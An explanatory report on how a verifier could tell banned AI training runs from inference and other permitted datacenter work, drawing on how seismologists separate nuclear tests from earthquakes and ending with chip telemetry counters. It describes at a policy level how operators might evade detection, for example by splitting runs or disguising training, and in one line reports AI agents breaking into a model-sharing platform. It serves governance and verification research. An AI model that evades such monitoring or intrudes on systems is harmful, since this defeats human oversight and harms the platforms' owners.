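# Telling banned AI training runs apart from permitted datacenter work

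## What a verifier would have to tell apart

An AI model like those behind today's chatbots consists of a very large collection of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure for combining them with an input. A training run is the computation that sets the weights. Inference is running the finished model, for example to answer a question or write a program. Both take place in datacenters on the same specialised chips, and both consist mostly of multiplying large matrices.

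Researchers and some legislators have proposed limits on the largest training runs, because those runs have produced the most capable models, and so probably the most dangerous ones. The proposals would mostly leave inference and other computing alone. Any such limit needs a verifier, a party that checks whether others comply, but the verifier will rarely get to read the code. Developers guard their code, data and weights as trade secrets, and states guard theirs even more closely. The verifier would therefore have to rely on physical traces of the work, such as power draw, heat, network traffic and the readings that chips report about themselves. Seismologists have done a comparable job since the late 1950s, when they began to use the waves that reach distant instruments to tell underground nuclear explosions from earthquakes. No ban or cap on large training runs appears to be in force as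 of December 2026, so the evidence on whether a verifier could tell banned runs from permitted work comes from experiments and proposals.

### Training and inference, step by step

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the forward pass, each layer of the model multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and passes the result to the next layer. The last layer outputs a probability for each possible next token. Inference repeats the forward pass without changing the weights. After each pass, the model picks a token, appends it to the text, and runs again to get the next one.

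Each training step begins with the same forward pass, on text whose continuation the developer already has. The loss measures how badly the model guessed that continuation. The backward pass then works from the last layer to the first to compute the gradient, which gives, for each weight, how much the loss would change if that weight moved a little. The optimizer update then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. A large run repeats this cycle on fresh text thousands or millions of times over weeks or months.

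The standard measure of a run's size is the FLOP (floating-point operation), a single addition or multiplication. A forward pass takes about 2 FLOP per weight per token. The backward pass takes about twice that, because each layer needs two matrix products of the same size, one for the gradient of its weights and one for the gradient it passes back to the previous layer. A full training step takes about 6 FLOP per weight per token, so a model with a trillion weights reaches 10^26 FLOP after roughly 17 trillion tokens. (Many current models use only some of their weights on each token, and then only those count.) *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) treats the extra energy of the backward pass as a physical constraint that no disguise removes. That holds for a given batch of text, but total energy use doesn't reveal training, because an operator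 who serves three times as many tokens uses about as much energy without training anything.

A large training run would take a single chip longer than a lifetime, so developers spread the work over thousands. Usually, each group of chips holds a copy of the model and processes its own share of the training text. The groups must average their gradients before every update to keep the copies identical. The whole cluster therefore repeats a synchronized cycle of computing gradients, exchanging them and updating the model. Groups of chips doing inference don't need to synchronize this way because each answers its own requests.

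Developers also train in stages. Pretraining, the stage described so far, teaches a model to predict text. The second stage, reinforcement learning, causes a verifier most of the trouble. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that this stage teaches a model to solve science problems, write code and be a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

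### What the proposals would forbid

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed an early and detailed design for verification. Shavit observed that training a model for public benefit looks the same from outside as training one for crime, because the hardware is the same and only the code and data differ. Uranium enrichment poses a similar problem, since the same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or, if run for longer and in a different configuration, bomb material. International inspectors police the difference anyway. Shavit's verifier would check facts about a run such as its total compute, the kind of data used and the resulting model's test scores. Governments could then require reports of runs above some size, require prior approval for them, or ban them. Shavit didn't specify that size because nobody could reliably predict a model's capabilities from its training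 compute.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, had the narrower goal of showing that known chips are not carrying out a large training run. Their verifier locates the chips, sets aside sites too small to matter, and checks the rest. A site might keep a record of its chips' work and show that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a violation. They too left the threshold to negotiators and used pretraining compute as a stand-in for risk. They added that a future agreement may have to cover inference or the later stages of training.

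*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes overseeing uses of thousands of AI chips for multiple months, a scope that is easier to quantify. It splits the task in two: checking that declared uses follow the rules, and checking that there are no undeclared ones. A 2025 draft international agreement by Aaron Scher and others goes further. As Rahman and Tajdari summarise it, governments would monitor and restrict or prohibit training above set compute thresholds while allowing inference, so the whole treaty depends on telling the two apart.

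Existing law requires less than a ban would. US Executive Order 14110, in effect from October 2023 until the government rescinded it in January 2025, required developers to report training runs of more than 10^26 operations but forbade nothing. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use the same figure to decide which developers owe safety duties. Those two states and Illinois have legislated on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes systemic risk in general-purpose models above 10^25 FLOP and puts extra duties on their makers. California is still working out how to apply its law, which *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) discusses.

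Newer proposals have more force. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Policy can still work on short timelines*, reported in November that California had proposed emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside laboratories, and that Representative Lori Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, to cover catastrophic risk from AI systems that improve themselves. Anthropic has already made a voluntary promise that resembles something a verifier might check. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks.

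If each chip does 4 x 10^14 useful FLOP per second, about 40 percent of the peak speed of an H100, a widely used NVIDIA datacenter chip, a run at the 10^26 line takes 2.5 x 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 2.9 million chip-days. On 100,000 chips, that is 29 days. A cluster of that size is realistic. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives more than 100,000 H100s as an example of what a frontier developer uses. At the same speed per chip, other sizes come out as follows.

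| Size of run | Chip-days | Time on 100,000 chips | Time on 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 290,000 | 2.9 days | 29 days |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2.9 million | 29 days | 290 days |
| 10^27 FLOP | 29 million | 290 days | about 8 years |

By the same arithmetic, 5,000 chips running for 90 days do about 1.6 x 10^25 FLOP. The scope Baker and colleagues chose therefore starts near 10^25 FLOP, well below the US reporting threshold.

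### Anthropic's disclosure and the 10^26 line

In the post of 4 December 2026, Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with under 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the same on social media. He clarified that the totals include reinforcement learning, according to the LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026).

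A ban at 10^26 would therefore have let most of those models through, however good the detectors. The gap also looks likely to last. Kaplan expects that a developer could stay at the frontier without any single run passing 10^26, because better algorithms now account for most of the growth in capability, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports McCandlish's argument that a rule based on 10^26 alone can miss strong models. McCandlish cited the Hugging Face incident, in which AI agents broke into a platform for sharing models, as a case that such a rule had failed to cover.

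Since June 2026 Anthropic has asked for a line at 10^25 FLOP instead. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that this would burden smaller developers and is about 100 times below the roughly 10^27 FLOP of leading models. His account of the frontier and Anthropic's can both be right, because Anthropic spoke of "most" models, and its largest ones may well have used more, as Vladimir Nesov pointed out in a reply to backslashN. Nesov guessed that Claude Fable 5.0 used 3 x 10^26 FLOP and that methods developed since then have cut the compute needed for an equally strong model to about 10^26. If so, a fixed line becomes about three times looser in well under a year.

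Chips can calculate with 16-bit numbers or, faster, with less precise 8-bit ones. Nesov estimates that 8-bit calculation is about twice as fast on older chips and 4.4 times as fast on NVIDIA's Rubin generation. A limit in FLOP that doesn't specify the precision therefore gives the operator leeway of roughly the same factor.

The disclosure is mostly bad news for verification. backslashN was referring to Plan A, a proposal to share advances in algorithms openly while monitoring every cluster big enough to exploit them. If smaller clusters suffice, unmonitored chips become dangerous sooner, and another commenter concluded that a pause could not last as long as Plan A's designers assumed. Shavit pointed out in 2023 that sellers had already shipped hundreds of thousands of chips without the security features his scheme needs. Because those chips are unmonitored, the scheme can catch only runs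 above a certain size. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) warned that laws on frontier AI largely assume that capability comes from ever larger pretraining, just as companies were turning to other methods.

Lowering the limit to 10^25 keeps up with changes in the models but makes the verifier's job harder. The table shows that a site with 10,000 chips could then break the rule in a month, so the verifier has many more sites to watch, and far more lawful work comes close to the limit.

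OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed a different measure, perplexity, which is the pretraining loss in another form. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomed the data but noted that perplexity covers only pretraining and that scores from different model families are hard to compare. A more basic problem is that an outside verifier can't measure a model's loss with a power meter or network tap, so a limit on perplexity would depend on people inside the lab. That is plausible between companies, since Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to accept embedded evaluators with access like that of staff, but much harder to imagine between rival states.

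Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, since experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all use large amounts of it. Anthropic described it as "among the most verifiable inputs" to that research, as quoted in Wheatley (2026), *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*. But if the compute that matters is no longer concentrated in one giant pretraining run, the verifier has to examine kinds of work that are much harder to tell apart.

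### Work that is neither plainly training nor plainly inference

Reinforcement learning is the most important of these. The model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and an update makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. The attempts, called rollouts, are ordinary inference.

If a run trains exactly once on every token it generates, generation makes up a quarter of the FLOP, since by the earlier count generating a token takes 2 FLOP per weight and training on it takes 6. Generation's share of chip time can be much larger, because a chip that generates text one token at a time spends much of its time fetching weights from memory. If we assume, for illustration, that it reaches only a tenth of the useful speed it reaches in training, generation takes 20 of every 26 chip-hours, or 77 percent. Developers can also put the two jobs on separate machines,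 and then most of the chips in the run never perform a backward pass.

A treaty also cannot treat reinforcement learning as a minor finishing step. OpenAI's figures, as relayed by 机器之心, show nearly the same pretraining loss for GPT-4o, o1 and o3 (0.904, 0.904 and 0.902), yet their scores on Anthropic's version of a combined capability index rose from 127 to 142.5 to 149. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss, 0.876, but scored only 137. Kaplan expects that a cap on pretraining alone would push laboratories towards smaller base models with very heavy reinforcement learning. He also expects that some might quietly move ordinary next-token prediction into the reinforcement-learning stage, which would relabel the work without physically disguising it.

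Synthetic data raises the same difficulty indirectly. One model generates text, and a developer later trains another model on it. In distillation, the second model is weaker and learns to imitate the first. Generating the text is pure inference and can happen months earlier, in another building or another company's datacenter. Some of it happens while serving customers. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) puts customer traffic that later feeds into training in its own category, and proposes that companies log whether each piece of inference does so. No sensor could supply that entry, because it depends on what somebody does with the text afterwards.

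Fine-tuning adjusts a finished model on a small set of examples. It is training, with a backward pass and an optimizer update, but it usually falls far below any proposed limit. LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a common and less resource-intensive form, trains only a small set of added weights. A detector could therefore correctly identify fine-tuning as training even when the treaty permits it.

Most research experiments are also small training runs, and there are a great many of them. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, modelled software progress as growing with research labour to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45, so doubling compute alone speeds progress by about 37 percent. Tadepalli concluded that the evidence favours restricting research compute. A company could break such a limit without any large training run.

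Measured shares for all this work are hard to find, since laboratories usually keep their training compute secret for competitive reasons. Anthropic announced in September 2026 that it tracks how it allocates its compute and published its method. Dean and Larsen give an example with invented numbers, in which a company uses 64 percent of its compute for research to improve capabilities, 19 percent for serving customers, 2 percent for customer traffic that it later trains on, 4 percent for safeguards, and 4 percent for other research, and leaves 7 percent idle. In their example of a slowdown, capabilities research falls to 20 percent and serving customers rises to 51 percent. They concede that "capabilities" research is hard to define precisely. Their scheme relies on company logs and outside auditors, and they argue that extra auditing could keep the error to about 6 percent even if a company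 tried hard to cheat. Physical measurement could support such an audit, for instance by showing that the logged hours add up, but it could not determine which work belongs in which category.

### Who the verifier is watching, and how it can go wrong

Shavit assumed an opponent who would gain from breaking the rule but would break it only if they could still appear compliant. Rahman and Tajdari distinguish two quite different parties that fit this description.

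One possible evader is a customer who rents chips from a cloud company. The customer chooses the programs but doesn't control the operating system or the hardware, so the cloud company can take its own readings and trust them. The customer's best options are to disguise the training as other work or to split a run among several providers so that each sees only part of it.

The other is an operator who owns the site, controls all the software on it, and may be a government. The verifier can't simply trust the chips' readings. Rahman and Tajdari's results for this case assume chips that stop the operator from switching off the counters, altering their values or feeding in false ones. Without such chips, the verifier needs its own instruments, such as power meters and network taps, and has to keep them secure inside the operator's building. Scher and Thiergart, considering states, judged that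 classifying work from measurements like power draw would probably be difficult against such an opponent. They thought it more feasible if the verifier had temporary access to the code and could therefore collect correctly labelled examples from the site.

A detector can fail against either party by missing real training or by flagging permitted work. The detection rate is the share of real training it flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of permitted work it flags. A detector that flags 950 of 1,000 stretches of training and 30 of 1,000 stretches of customer service has a detection rate of 95 percent and a false-alarm rate of 3 percent. A single accuracy figure mixes the two rates and depends on how much of each kind of work the test contained.

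Many detectors produce a probability of training rather than a yes or no, so whoever runs one must choose the level at which it raises an alarm. A lower level catches more training but also flags more innocent users. Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator hunting for covert runs to set the level low and accept the extra false alarms, while a cloud company would set it higher to avoid accusing paying customers.

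## How seismologists separate explosions from earthquakes

Seismologists have had to balance missed violations against false alarms for more than sixty years. In 1958, experts meeting in Geneva recognised that seismic waves might be the only way to detect and identify an underground nuclear explosion. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear test explosions, opened for signature in 1996. Between 1958 and then, according to *Forensic Seismology and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (Bowers and Selby, 2009), the main technical difficulty was picking underground explosions out of the many thousands of earthquakes that happen each year.

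The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty will take effect only when every state on a fixed list has ratified it, but an organisation in Vienna already runs its monitoring network. The network is planned to have 170 seismic stations, 50 of which send data continuously, and other instruments that record sound in the oceans and the air or collect radioactive particles and gases. The radioactivity measurements are needed because seismic waves can show that an explosion happened but not that it was nuclear, since a chemical explosion of the same size produces similar waves.

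Seismologists distinguish explosions from earthquakes using discriminants, which are measured quantities whose values differ between the two kinds of source. Two of the main discriminants are the ratio of surface waves to body waves and the ratio of P waves to S waves. Seismologists also estimate how deep the source was and compare the recorded waves with waves calculated from a model. They adopted the two ratios mainly because the ratios had separated past explosions from past earthquakes, and theory still explains the earthquakes much better than the explosions.

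### Detecting an event and identifying it

Seismologists measure size on logarithmic scales, where each unit is a tenfold increase in wave amplitude. Body-wave magnitude, mb, comes from P waves, the compression waves that travel through the Earth and arrive first. Surface-wave magnitude, Ms, comes from Rayleigh waves, which are slower and travel along the surface. An explosion of a few kilotons or less, in firm contact with the rock, registers at about mb 4, according to *A Review of Broadband Regional Discrimination Studies of NTS Explosions* (Taylor, 1995). The same explosion muffled in a large cavity might reach only 2.5.

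Locating an event usually requires detections at three stations. At least three of the 50 continuous stations can detect events below mb 3.5 from almost anywhere on land, 90 percent of the time. Identifying an event is harder than detecting it, and for events thousands of kilometres away, Bowers and Selby put the identification threshold about half a magnitude unit above the detection threshold, or roughly three times the amplitude. A station may record the first P wave clearly while the weaker waves needed for comparison are lost in background noise.

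The half unit matters because small earthquakes are common. The world has about 7,000 earthquakes a year at mb 4 and above, more than 20,000 at 3.5 and above, and more than 60,000 at 3 and above. A few hundred mining explosions a year also reach mb 3. Lowering the threshold from 4 to 3 multiplies the number of events to identify by more than eight. Stations within roughly 1,700 km of the source could lower the identification threshold almost to the detection threshold, but only if analysts could trust a discriminant measured at a single station.

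### Surface waves against body waves

In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other along a fault, releasing a lot of shear energy, much of which travels as surface waves. An explosion pushes outward in all directions from a small volume, so more of its energy leaves as compression. At the same body-wave magnitude (mb), an explosion therefore usually has a smaller surface-wave magnitude (Ms). Seismologists established this pattern from observations in the 1960s. Coyne, Bobrov and colleagues (2012), in *CTBTO*, describe it as the most effective screening technique in use at the Vienna data centre.

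The data centre screens events using the line Ms = 1.25 mb - 2.2. It counts an event as an earthquake if it lies above the line after an allowance for measurement error, and otherwise keeps it on the list as a possible explosion. India's nuclear test of 11 May 1998 had an mb of 5.0, which puts the line at an Ms of 1.25 x 5.0 - 2.2 = 4.05. The measured Ms was 3.3, well below the line. The table gives the same calculation for four other events, with the magnitudes for 2009 taken from Anderson and Selby (2012), *Toward Joint Hypothesis-Tests Seismic Event Screening Analysis*.

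| Event | mb | Ms | Line at that mb | Position | What it was |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India, 1998 | 5.0 | 3.3 | 4.05 | 0.75 below | Nuclear test |
| Pakistan, 28 May 1998 | 4.9 | 3.44 | 3.93 | 0.49 below | Nuclear test |
| Lop Nor, China, 2003 | 4.3 | 3.63 | 3.18 | 0.45 above | Earthquake |
| North Korea, 2006 | 3.94 | 2.83 | 2.73 | 0.10 above | Nuclear test |
| North Korea, 2009 | 4.62 | 3.69 | 3.58 | 0.11 above | Nuclear test |

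Both North Korean tests fall just on the earthquake side of the data centre's line, although North Korea announced them. The line misclassifies them partly because its slope implies that Ms grows faster than mb as explosions get bigger, whereas a standard model of explosions suggests that the two grow at the same rate. Anderson and Selby's calibration uses a slope of 1, with a typical explosion at Ms = mb - 1.4. Such an explosion lies 0.45 below the line at mb 5, 0.2 below it at mb 4, and on it at mb 3.2. The screen is therefore weakest for small explosions, which a cheat would be most likely to choose.

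That can't be the whole explanation, because the North Korean tests also have a higher Ms than other explosions of similar mb, as Selby (2015) pointed out about the first three in *Towards a physical understanding of the mb:Ms Event Screening Criterion*. India's test also produced Rayleigh waves that were upside down compared with those of a simple explosion, at every station that recorded them. The usual explanation is that the blast released strain already stored in the surrounding rock, and that the waves from this release were stronger than the explosion's own. At Shagan River, a Soviet test site in Kazakhstan, 4 of 71 explosions produced reversed waves in every direction. Bowers and Selby observe that if the released strain can dominate the surface waves, it isn't clear why the method should work for explosions of any size.

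The data centre also made a mistake in setting the line. It had few explosion records of its own, so its staff took magnitudes from a US earthquake catalogue and corrected them for the average difference between the two catalogues. They measured that difference on earthquakes, for which the data centre's mb values were 0.4 lower, but later studies found almost no difference in mb for explosions. The mistake happened to move the line in the cautious direction, towards keeping explosions on the list, yet the North Korean tests still crossed it.

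Anderson and Selby traced a further error to the statistics. They start from the assumption that an event is an explosion and ask how surprising its magnitudes would then be:

Z = (Ms - mb + 1.4) / √(0.15 + 0.1/n)

Here n is the number of stations, 0.1 is the variance of the noise at each station, and 0.15 is the variance of the model's own error. Averaging over more stations reduces the noise but not the model error, since every station records the same unusual explosion. For the 2009 test, with 27 stations, Z is about 1.2. An explosion would give a value at least that high 12 percent of the time, which is too often to rule one out. If both variances shrank with the number of stations, the same test would lie nearly five standard errors from the value expected for an explosion, and a screener would confidently call it an earthquake, which is the wrong answer that the error estimate in common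 use gave.

The correction makes the test less likely to wrongly dismiss an explosion, but it also makes real earthquakes harder to dismiss. Under the same formula, using the 12 stations that measured its surface waves, the Lop Nor earthquake lies only 1.8 standard errors from a typical explosion (a probability of about 3 percent).

Small events may not produce surface waves that analysts can measure, and the formula can't be used without them. Taylor reports that at four stations around the Nevada Test Site, analysts often couldn't measure surface waves from explosions below mb 3.5 to 4, although they could for earthquakes down to about mb 2.5. Taylor suggested treating the absence of measurable surface waves as evidence itself.

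### P waves against S waves

S waves shake the ground from side to side as they travel. A perfectly spherical explosion in uniform rock would send out none, while a slipping fault sends out many, so the ratio of P to S amplitude should be higher for explosions. This comparison works best on vibrations above about 2 Hz, recorded within a couple of thousand kilometres.

*Body-Wave Methods of Distinguishing between Explosions, Collapses, and Earthquakes* (Walter, Dodge and colleagues) compares two magnitude 5.7 events recorded by one station in Utah from about 300 km away. One was Atrisco, a 138-kiloton US nuclear test in 1982, and the other was a nearby earthquake in 1993. The earthquake record has a strong Lg wave, made of S waves trapped in the Earth's crust, which is absent from the explosion record. The same ratio, measured at a station in northeast China, cleanly separated all six North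 Korean tests between 2006 and 2017 from the region's earthquakes. The mb:Ms method has trouble with these tests.

Real explosions produce some S waves, however, and nobody can fully predict how many. US researchers set off chemical explosions surrounded by instruments in Nevada, and the results suggest that the fast S waves come from hard rock slipping along existing cracks. Slower ones seem to come mostly from other waves scattering off irregularities near the source. The method has also failed on some Soviet tests buried much deeper than they needed to be. It identified the North Korean tests even though some were probably overburied too, and Walter and colleagues conclude that more experiments and modelling are needed to explain the difference.

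Eight and a half minutes after the 2017 test, the ground above it apparently collapsed, and the event's P/S ratio resembled an earthquake's. Comparing low-frequency with high-frequency S waves separated the collapse from both the explosions and the earthquakes, because it produced little high-frequency vibration.

A sound discriminant can fail when seismic waves are matched to the wrong event, as happened with Pakistan's test of 28 May 1998. An automated process combined the P wave from a nearby earthquake with the S wave from the explosion and got a ratio that didn't look like an explosion's. For India's test 17 days earlier, the US catalogue had listed surface waves from a different event, which misled several researchers. In both cases the methods worked once analysts had matched the waves to the right source. Pakistan's next test, on 30 May, had a different problem, because surface waves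 from an earthquake in Afghanistan about half an hour earlier obscured its own.

The Vienna data centre still calculates a P/S score but no longer uses it to dismiss events in its routine screen, because doing so might dismiss an explosion. Specialists use the P/S method, which is the best one for small explosions, when they look at a suspicious event individually.

### Depth

The depth criterion has the simplest physical basis. Nobody can place a bomb 10 km underground, so a source deeper than that must be natural. A shallow source could be an explosion or an earthquake, because many earthquakes are shallow too.

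Measuring depth is the hard part. P waves bound for distant stations leave the source steeply downward, so a deeper source makes them all arrive a little earlier. An earlier start time has the same effect, so arrival times alone can't separate the two. A better clue is the echo, a wave that goes up, bounces off the surface and then follows the direct wave. The delay between the two waves gives the depth, but analysts have found these echoes harder to identify reliably than they expected, and the echo from a very shallow source merges with the direct wave.

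The data centre therefore asks for 97.5 percent confidence that the source is deeper than 10 km, and adds a margin, such as 20 km, for errors in its model of the Earth. At those settings, the depth criterion removed about 15 percent of the events analysts had reviewed. Rg, a surface wave that indicates a depth of less than about 3 km, is a stronger sign of a shallow source, but it fades quickly and stations rarely record it more than 150 km from the source.

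Depth also settled the Pakistani case. The test's mb and Ms values fell between those of earlier explosions and ordinary earthquakes, so it could have been mistaken for an earthquake deep in the crust or below it. Most stations recorded unusually complicated P waves, which made the test harder to identify. But stations in Australia, Antarctica and the United States recorded simple P waves, which don't fit an earthquake at 5 km or deeper. The source therefore had to be shallow, and its magnitudes were suspicious for a shallow earthquake.

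### Fitting a model to the whole record

The remaining method is to calculate the waves that a given source at a given depth would send through a model of the Earth, and compare them with the recordings. Analysts use it on hard cases, such as the disturbance near Lop Nor, China's nuclear test site, on 13 March 2003. Its P waves were simple and their first movement was upward everywhere, as an explosion's would be. Seismologists collected records from 16 stations, many outside the treaty's network, and found that the surface waves fitted a fault slipping about 6 km down. Shallow earthquakes on steep thrust faults look much like explosions because they also push the ground up towards distant stations and can send out weak surface waves.

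Modelling can reveal details of an explosion, such as its depth. When the Russian submarine Kursk sank in August 2000, instruments in northern Norway, about 470 km away, recorded two disturbances. The spectrum of the second rose and fell every 1.45 Hz, which is typical of a gas bubble pulsing underwater. It also had gaps near 6 and 12 Hz, which a model reproduces for a source on the sea floor under 120 metres of water. Seismologists estimated that the explosion was equivalent to about five tons of TNT.

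A more general version solves for the moment tensor, a set of numbers describing the forces at the source. Analysts can divide it into a change of volume, a slip along a fault, and a remainder. Ogden, Selby and colleagues did this in *Calculating Full Moment Tensor Solutions using Earthquake and Announced Nuclear Test Datasets* (2025) for the six North Korean tests, the 2017 collapse and five earthquakes of mb 3.4 to 3.8. Expansion made up at least half of the solution for every explosion, the collapse came out as a closing crack, and the earthquakes were mostly slip. The three kinds of event fall in separate groups on a standard plot.

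However, the answers depended on the analyst's choices. When Ogden and colleagues filtered the collapse records to a higher frequency band, the best solution became an explosion, which still matched 46 percent of the variation in the records. When they shifted the records in time by the amounts that had suited the explosion, the collapse came out as mostly slip, though the match fell to 18 percent. A poor fit can reveal a wrong solution. The explosion fitted worse than the best solution overall, but an analyst who didn't know the right answer might still have accepted it. The method also works poorly below about magnitude 3.5, because the slow waves it needs are too weak.

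### Measured error rates

The best controlled comparison comes from the western United States, where the government knows when and where it set off its explosions. Taylor reviewed a study of 233 Nevada explosions and 130 earthquakes, with magnitudes from about 2.5 to 6.5, recorded at four stations. Each of the twelve discriminants tested misclassified between a few percent and 40 percent of events at a single station, and averaging over the four stations reduced the worst error rate to 25 percent. Those rates cover only events with usable measurements, usually 50 to 75 percent of the total. Combining discriminants helped, because mb:Ms works above about mb 4 and comparing slow waves with fast ones works better below that.

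These rates also depend on where one draws the line, as they do for a detector of training runs. Taylor chooses the best line based on how likely an explosion is in the first place and how much weight to give each kind of mistake, and says that these weights "depend wholly on political judgments".

*Seismic discrimination of controlled explosions and earthquakes near Mount St. Helens* reports much better results at short range. The researchers compared 23 borehole explosions with 406 earthquakes, all below magnitude 3.5 and mostly within 120 km of the instruments. Using the median P/S ratio from 16 or more stations, they correctly identified at least 98 percent of the explosions and wrongly flagged at most 6.3 percent of the earthquakes. Results were worse with four or fewer stations. The detection rate is uncertain because there were so few explosions. Even a method that caught all 23 could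 have a true miss rate as high as 12 percent, at 95 percent confidence. The method worked best at 10 to 18 Hz, far above the frequencies that work at long range, so a verifier would need a dense network of instruments close to the site.

The newest figures for the worldwide screen come from *Statistical Comparison between the SSEB and the REB*, a 2025 poster by Villagrán, Mialle and Graham that covers 25 years of the Vienna data centre's lists. Since 2009, analysts there have usually reviewed between 34,000 and 39,000 events a year, typically split as follows.

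| Outcome | Share of reviewed events | Events a year, if 36,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissed as natural or non-nuclear | 32% | 11,500 |
| Not considered, because below mb 3.5 | 35% | 12,600 |
| Too little data to judge | 19% | 6,800 |
| Judged, but not dismissed | 14% | 5,000 |

The automatic screen removes only about half of the events it is applied to. The share grows with magnitude, from 45 percent between mb 3.5 and 4 to 95 percent above mb 6. Almost all of the 5,000 events that remain are surely earthquakes, so the share left over is not an error rate. A government concerned about a particular region has to examine the remaining events there more closely.

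Machine learning has not yet changed this picture much. *Implementation of Machine Learning Algorithms for Seismic Events Classification* (2025) compared seven standard algorithms on seven classes of event, including nuclear explosions, chemical explosions and mine collapses. The best, a random forest (a vote among many decision trees), reached 93.5 percent accuracy. That figure pools all seven classes, including three kinds of earthquake, so it doesn't show how often the algorithm missed a nuclear explosion. *Exploration of Machine Learning Methods to Seismic Event Discrimination* (Kharita, Denolle and colleagues, 2025) compared random forests with neural networks at separating earthquakes, explosions, surface events such as landslides, and noise, using about 200,000 recordings of more than 70,000 events in the Pacific Northwest. It then tested the models on surface events from around the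 world and on blasts recorded at close range. Tests on data unlike the training data matter more for a treaty, because a violator won't choose a site that resembles the training data.

### Calibration by region, and looking for outliers

Seismic waves change as they travel, depending on the rocks they cross. Some crust blocks Lg, so an earthquake on the far side of it can show the high P/S ratio of an explosion. Readings from nearby instruments can also differ. Across one array in Norway, P waves from the same distant event differed in amplitude by a factor of up to eight, and across a network in Kyrgyzstan by a factor of 20. Analysts therefore correct the readings at each station using known events from the surrounding region. In the data centre's scheme, the correction uses a worldwide average wherever there are no known events, so the screen would be least reliable for a hidden test in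 such a place.

Known explosions are even scarcer. States have carried out most of their nuclear tests at a handful of sites, so the records reflect the rock and burial practices at those sites as well as the nature of explosions. The records also come from a time when testers cared about containing radioactivity but seldom about hiding the seismic waves. *Seismic discrimination between earthquakes and explosions in the Middle East*, a Lawrence Livermore study, used mine and quarry blasts as substitutes. At a station in Morocco, the P/S ratio partly separated earthquakes from probable blasts, which the researchers identified by looking for clusters of similar events during working hours. Results for quarry blasts in Israel were mixed.

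Selective records can also mislead in a simpler way. Taylor's example is a collection with only earthquakes below mb 4 and only explosions above it. Any classifier trained on it could score perfectly using size alone, and would then label every small explosion an earthquake. The safeguard is to use quantities that differ between sources for a physical reason and don't simply track size, such as the difference between mb and Ms. A verifier of AI training would have an advantage over seismologists, who can't order more nuclear tests, because it could run as many labelled training jobs as it can afford. It would still have to show that what it learned on its own chips holds in other operators' datacenters.

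Because explosion records are scarce, Bowers and Selby find outlier detection an attractive alternative. The analyst describes a region's earthquakes, which are usually plentiful, and flags any event that doesn't fit, without having to decide first what an explosion there would look like. This approach suited North Korea's 2006 test because it was the first at a new location. Two groups found that the test's P/S ratios lay outside the range of the region's earthquakes, though its mb and Ms did not.

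Outliers can be mine tremors or unusual earthquakes as well as explosions, so a specialist has to examine each one, and the method works only if there are few enough to examine. Analysts can measure the false-alarm rate in advance from earthquakes alone, but the detection rate depends on explosions that nobody has yet set off in that region.

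## Reading the chip's own counters

Rahman and Tajdari built their detector on the measurements that are easiest to collect, the ones every NVIDIA chip already records about itself. Any program on the host computer can read them through the NVIDIA Management Library (NVML), which datacenter staff use to spot idle or overheating chips. The detector reads nine of these counters once a second.

| Counter | What it measures |
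|---|---|
| GPU utilization | Share of the time that the chip was running any program at all |
| Memory utilization | Share of the time that the chip was reading or writing its memory |
| Memory used | Megabytes in use |
| Power draw | Watts |
| Temperature | Degrees Celsius |
| SM clock | Speed of the chip's compute cores |
| Memory clock | Speed of its memory |
| PCIe sent and PCIe received (two counters) | Traffic between the chip and the host computer |

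The counters contain none of the code, weights or text, so an operator gives away few secrets by sharing them. Reading them doesn't measurably slow the chip, and every NVIDIA chip since the Pascal generation of 2016 supplies them. Some are cruder than their names suggest. Utilization, for example, reads 100 percent whenever a chip runs a program without pause, however small the program, so power draw is a better guide to how hard the chip is working. The power figure is fairly accurate as long as nobody interferes with it. Rahman and Tajdari put a plug meter on a desktop computer and found that during ordinary work each extra watt the chip reported matched an extra 0.97 watts at the wall.

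### From readings to a verdict

A single reading is nearly useless because many kinds of work draw 600 watts. The detector therefore uses a window, usually 30 seconds long, with 30 readings from each of the nine counters, or 270 numbers. It condenses these into 166 features. Most are ordinary statistics, thirteen for each counter, such as the average, the maximum and the spread, and many of these describe the level at which the chip is working.

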